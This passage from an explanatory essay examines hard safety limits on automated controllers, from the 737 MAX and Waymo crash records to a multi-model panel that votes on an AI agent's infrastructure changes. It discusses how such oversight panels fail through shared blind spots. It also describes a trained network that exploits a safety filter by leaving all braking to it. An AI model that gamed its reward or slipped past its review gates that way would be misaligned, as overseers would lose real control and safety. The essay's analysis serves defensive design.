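The agent writes down what it wants to change and what must remain true afterwards. It attaches a record of the measurements and reasoning behind the proposal. A panel of models then reviews the proposal and the record. Each model has a role, such as checking security or protecting databases, and can read information about the system but cannot change anything. The models vote, and the gate acts only if the votes meet a threshold, which is stricter for riskier changes. Some roles have a veto.

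The researchers tested this on 500 scenarios involving databases, access permissions and cloud systems. A single reviewer model approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%. The typical review took between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. That is fast enough for a firewall change, but a car at 30 m/s would travel between 44 and 124 m in that time.

The panel works only if its members make different mistakes. If three reviewers each independently approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, and a change needed approval from all three, about 0.6% of unsafe changes would get through. If they all made the same mistakes, 18.5% would still get through. As with the shared camera, models from one family often share training data and therefore blind spots, so the system requires a mix of families. When it has no better evidence, it treats two models from the same family as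 likely to fail together.

The reduction is large, but the 0.3% rate should be treated with some caution. He and Yu tested their own system on scenarios written to resemble real infrastructure. The rate excludes the scenarios they classed as ambiguous, where a rule that needs judgment is hardest to apply. With 500 scenarios in total, it probably also reflects only a handful of different failures.

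The panel also differs from the monitors in the previous section, which were simple enough to prove things about. A designer can prove that the panel's simple gate never acts without enough votes, but nobody can prove that the votes are right, because they come from models much like the one under review. RSS has a milder version of this problem because it applies exact arithmetic to estimated speeds.

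Software designers, unlike road engineers, can make many actions reversible. When a company keeps deleted files for 30 days, an agent's mistaken deletion does no lasting harm if someone notices it within that time. Part of "do no damage" then becomes "never permanently erase a file until 30 days after its deletion", which a gate can enforce by checking a date. Keeping the files takes up storage, however, and the agent in the backup example was deleting files because a disk was nearly full. Some actions also cannot be undone. A gate can delay an email or a payment for a few minutes, but once a customer's records are on the public internet, closing the firewall will not make them private again.

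## When does a hard envelope do harm?

A mechanism that can overrule its controller will sometimes do so when the controller is right. On most railways this causes a needless stop and delays passengers, but in the air or in fast traffic the same mistake can be fatal.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, a model that entered service in 2017. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames design flaws, wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, and management failures at Boeing and its regulator.

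Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. If the angle between the aircraft's nose and the oncoming air grew too large, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

On both flights, the sensor in use gave a false high reading. The review that the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, published before the MAX returned to service explains how the design made this fault so dangerous:

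1. The false reading triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down.
2. The pilots raised the nose with a switch that moves the stabiliser the other way.
3. When they released the switch, MCAS reset. Five seconds later it pushed the nose down again, because the reading was still high.
4. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of how far it had already moved.
5. After several commands, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator, the hinged part of the tail.

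On the Ethiopian flight this happened four times, and the aircraft hit the ground six minutes after takeoff, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. A penalty brake cannot escalate like this, because the worst it can do is stop the train.

Courthouse News reports that federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation, according to Fortune (2020). Amtrak had made a similar mistake at Frankford Junction, where its protection depended on how it expected engineers to behave.

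Pilots could oppose MCAS, so it was not strictly a hard envelope. After the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for a stabiliser that moves unexpectedly, but the second crash happened four months later. A false reading would have been even more dangerous if the pilots had been unable to oppose MCAS. This is a good reason to be wary of any automatic system that pilots cannot override.

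Boeing's repair kept MCAS but made it compare both angle-of-attack sensors, act only once each time the angle rises too high, and stop while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* argues that MCAS needed remarkably little change to make a false activation harmless.

If the two sensors disagree, MCAS now switches off. The computer doesn't have to identify the faulty sensor, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. A protection that must keep working after a sensor fails would need a third sensor, so that the computer could identify the faulty one by comparing all three.

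### Braking for nothing

Many cars brake automatically when their sensors detect an imminent collision. In March 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Hondas that allegedly braked with nothing in the way. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists 46 complaints, including three crashes or fires and two incidents with injuries, among an estimated 250,712 vehicles. Honda knew of 412 reports that might be related, about one for every 600 vehicles. Honda suggested that some customers had misunderstood the system, according to NHTSA's summary in *Forward Collision Avoidance*.

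NHTSA began a fuller engineering analysis in January 2025, covering an estimated 295,125 vehicles (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025). The Detroit Bureau describes a separate investigation of Honda Accords and CR-Vs that began with 278 complaints. Complaints don't establish how often the brakes come on needlessly, since some drivers who complain may have missed a real hazard and other drivers never report a brief false alarm.

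Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) brakes at 6 m/s² for no reason. The car behind is 30 m back, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes just as hard. By the time he responds, his car is going 9 m/s faster than the one in front. The difference stays the same while both cars brake, so he hits it at a relative speed of about 20 mph. On a railway, signals normally keep the following train far enough back to stop.

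Whether a guard saves lives overall depends on how often it is wrong and how dangerous its mistakes are. If a controller makes a fatal error once in 10,000 trips, a guard that prevents all of these errors but brakes needlessly once in 100 trips saves lives overall only if fewer than one in 100 needless stops is fatal. Most railways could easily meet that condition. A guard that brakes hard on a busy motorway might need far fewer false alarms, which is why the aircraft ground-collision system puts avoiding interference ahead of preventing crashes.

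### Stopping in the wrong place

Stopping can also be the wrong response to a real problem. In October 2025, a routing error sent a driverless Waymo taxi that was not qualified for freeways onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. The taxi stopped in the right lane about 30 m past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Just over two minutes later, a car trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

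Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews this crash and 77 others between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. When the Waymo contributed to a crash, its mistake was nearly always too much caution, such as stopping where it shouldn't have.

No fixed rule about stopping is always right, even after a collision. In 2023, a driverless Cruise car stopped with a woman underneath it, then pulled over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet. A rule to stay put would have prevented the dragging. But the same rule would have harmed a teenager in Arizona in 2025, who got out of a moving Waymo that ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

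A whole-trip monitor like the one Tsai and Hariri tested could have kept the taxi off the ramp while it still had somewhere safe to stop. The Cruise and Arizona cases are harder because the right action depended on what was under the car.

### What caution costs

A worst-case envelope also blocks actions that would have been safe. Suppose a car's stopping distance depends on five conditions, such as the grip of the road and the wear on its brakes, and each is at its worst once in 100 trips. If the conditions are independent, all five are at their worst together once in 10 billion trips. A designer who assumes all five are always at their worst will slow the car on every trip to guard against that combination.

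But bad conditions, like Bostian's two lapses, often have a common cause. Heavy rain can reduce grip and blind the sensors at the same time. Designers therefore need evidence about which conditions occur together before they relax worst-case assumptions.

Some of the caution comes from the mathematics. To predict everywhere a vehicle could go, a monitor may slightly overestimate the region at each step so that it leaves nothing out. Jäger and colleagues explain that these errors accumulate and cause needless interventions. If each step made the region 5% wider than necessary, it would be about seven times too wide after 40 steps.

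How a filter corrects a robot can matter as much as the limit it enforces. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) compares two filters for robots that learned tasks by imitating demonstrations. One used a control barrier function, which changes the robot's commands near a person. The other kept the robot on its planned path and only slowed it down. In simulation, the task success rate was 51% higher with the filter that only slowed the robot.

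The slowing filter probably did better because it kept the robot in positions like those in its training examples. A network that has learned to reach for an object from the left may not respond usefully after a filter moves its arm to the right. Slowing down avoids this, but it works only where a slow or stationary robot is safe.

### Training with the filter on

Designers can avoid some unfamiliar states by including the filter in training. The methods in this and the next part use reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and training adjusts it to earn more reward. With the filter on, the robot carries out the corrected action, so the network's training includes what happens after a correction.

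*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that hard limits during training need not interfere with learning or leave the final controller worse, as is commonly feared. In the long run, a network trained behind a suitable filter, with no information about how the filter works, can perform as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind. An overcautious filter can still hurt performance, because training cannot recover safe actions that the filter always blocks.

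*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports an experiment with a drifting vehicle in which the network learned sooner and earned more reward on average with a filter than without it. The filter corrected the steering heavily at first, and some attempts still ended early because the vehicle strayed too far from its path. As training continued, the attempts lasted longer and the corrections became smaller.

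*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies the idea to robots that compete against an opponent. Each robot keeps the same filter in training and in use, which the researchers consider critical. The network learns tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections, because a correction at the wrong moment can help the opponent. If a designer later changed the filter, perhaps because the brakes were worn, the network could again face corrections it had never experienced.

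### Leaning on the filter

Training behind a filter can also teach a network to depend on it. If a network learning to drive a train earns more reward for arriving sooner, and a filter brakes for every curve, the fastest strategy is to command full power all the way and leave the braking to the filter. The proof above still holds under this strategy, because it covers only the network and filter together.

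The network would then be unable to slow for a curve by itself, so every failure of the filter would cause an overspeed. At the failure rates in the earlier example of overreliance, that would happen once in 1,000 approaches, ten times the rate for an engineer without PTC.

The robots in the competitive game had an incentive to avoid corrections because each one lost them points. The train network has no such incentive if the filter brakes as efficiently as a good driver would. A designer can create that incentive by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes.

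The size of the penalty for an intervention determines how far the network stays from the limit. Suppose the network loses one point for each second of delay, and braking earlier makes an intervention less likely. The table shows the average total points lost to delay and interventions for three possible penalties.

| Delay from braking early | Chance of intervention | Total cost, penalty of 5 | Total cost, penalty of 20 | Total cost, penalty of 1,000 |
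|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.5 | 10 | 500 |
| 5 seconds | 5% | 5.3 | 6 | 55 |
| 10 seconds | 0.5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 15 |

With a penalty of 5, the network does best by leaving half of the slowdowns to the filter. A penalty of 20 makes it give up five seconds, and a penalty of 1,000 makes it give up ten. The penalty thus reintroduces some of the performance loss that a precise filter was supposed to avoid.

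*FAITH* (2026) instead puts no safety term in the task reward. It trains the network through the filter so that the network can adapt to interventions, and it trains the safety components separately. Otherwise, each adjustment to the network would have to balance two aims that may conflict.

As the network gets safer, it produces fewer dangerous situations for the safety components to learn from. *FAITH* therefore stores earlier unsafe and borderline experiences and keeps training the filter on them. The resulting filter is still an approximation, and the mathematical guarantee does not extend to the finished controller.

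Whichever approach designers choose, they can check whether the finished network depends on the filter by running it in a simulator with the filter off. Any rise in violations would show how much of the safety came from the filter. Designers could also turn the filter off at random during training, so that the full-power strategy sometimes ended in a simulated crash.

### Judging a driver by its crashes

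Some people would judge a learned driver by its record, as insurers judge people, instead of arguing about envelopes. A crash record includes harm from needless stops as well as missed hazards, while checking compliance with a rule shows only whether the driver followed it. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a Waymo hit a child while obeying the 25 mph limit, so a guard that enforced the posted limit would not have intervened. The car was 40 feet outside a school zone with a limit of 15 mph. Understanding AI reports Waymo's account that it had braked from 17 to 6 mph.

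Waymo has the best current record, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 |
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 |
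| Any injury, between vehicles at intersections | 15 | 404 |
| Any injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 88 | 169 |

The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, though Waymo's rate is still about half the human rate. The smaller improvement fits the finding that Waymos sometimes stop where other drivers don't expect it, but even a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

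The injury-crash figure for human drivers includes an upward correction because people do not report about a third of these crashes to the police. Without that correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The comparison covers surface streets, not freeways, and Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has mapped.

Independent researchers reached a similar conclusion from a smaller sample. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It found that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their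 mileage.

If these figures are right, Waymo's cars would have about 310 fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 100 million miles. If a requirement for hard envelopes kept the cars off the road for that distance and people drove those miles instead, the requirement would have to prevent a comparable amount of harm later to offset the additional crashes.

But this crash record is of learned driving within fixed limits. Waymo says its car is "designed to follow the speed limit", and the freeway incident shows that it also has limits on where it may go. These limits may not be hard envelopes, since the same software could choose the speed and apply the limit. The crash record measures the whole system, so it does not show how much the learned parts contributed and how much the rules around them did.

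### How many miles are enough?

Deaths are rare enough that even this record says little about them. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in N miles is e^(−rN). Setting this chance to 5% gives

rN = ln 20 ≈ 3, so r ≈ 3/N.

This is the rule of three, which also gave the limits on failure rates in the earlier robot tests.

Human drivers travel close to 100 million miles between fatal crashes, according to TechYes (2023). A driverless fleet would therefore need to travel about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers. Showing that it was ten times safer would take 3 billion. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

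A single fatal crash raises the requirement. The table gives the highest rate still consistent with 271.3 million miles, calculated by the same method.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |

The number to use depends on whether to count every death involving a Waymo or only those its driving helped cause. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. The Dallas death falls outside the 271.3 million miles, but the same choice applies to it.

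The human baseline needs the same care. Waymo points out that a crash often involves more than one vehicle, so miles between crashes overstate how far the average vehicle travels before being in one. Counting crashes per vehicle would give human drivers a higher crash rate and make it easier for Waymo to show an improvement.

Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the spring of 2026. At that pace, it would reach 3 billion miles in about 13 years. It reportedly plans to have five times as many cars, which could cut that to less than three years. Mileage is therefore less of a lasting obstacle than it was when driverless fleets were small.

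Software updates are a harder problem because the total combines many versions. If a new version drove 20 million miles without a fatal crash, that evidence alone would support only an upper limit of 15 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Results from older versions are still informative if the versions are similar, but they can't rule out a new fault.

The calculation also assumes that crashes are independent, but cars that share software can fail together. In April 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, China, some of them on freeways, and several crashes appear to have followed. Millions of earlier miles without incident would have provided little evidence about the risk of such a failure.

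A good crash record can also hide repeated violations of a simple rule. In November 2026, the US regulator began examining whether Waymo had fixed a fault that let its cars pass school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the incidents happened after the company said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools had earlier recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, including one while a student was crossing the street.

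If such a violation injured a child once in 10,000 times, 25 violations would almost certainly not show up in the injury figures. Checking whether the car obeys the rule would reveal the fault the first time it failed to stop for a bus. Enforcing the rule is harder, because the guard would have to recognise the bus and its lights, and an error in the car's perception could mislead both the driver and the guard.
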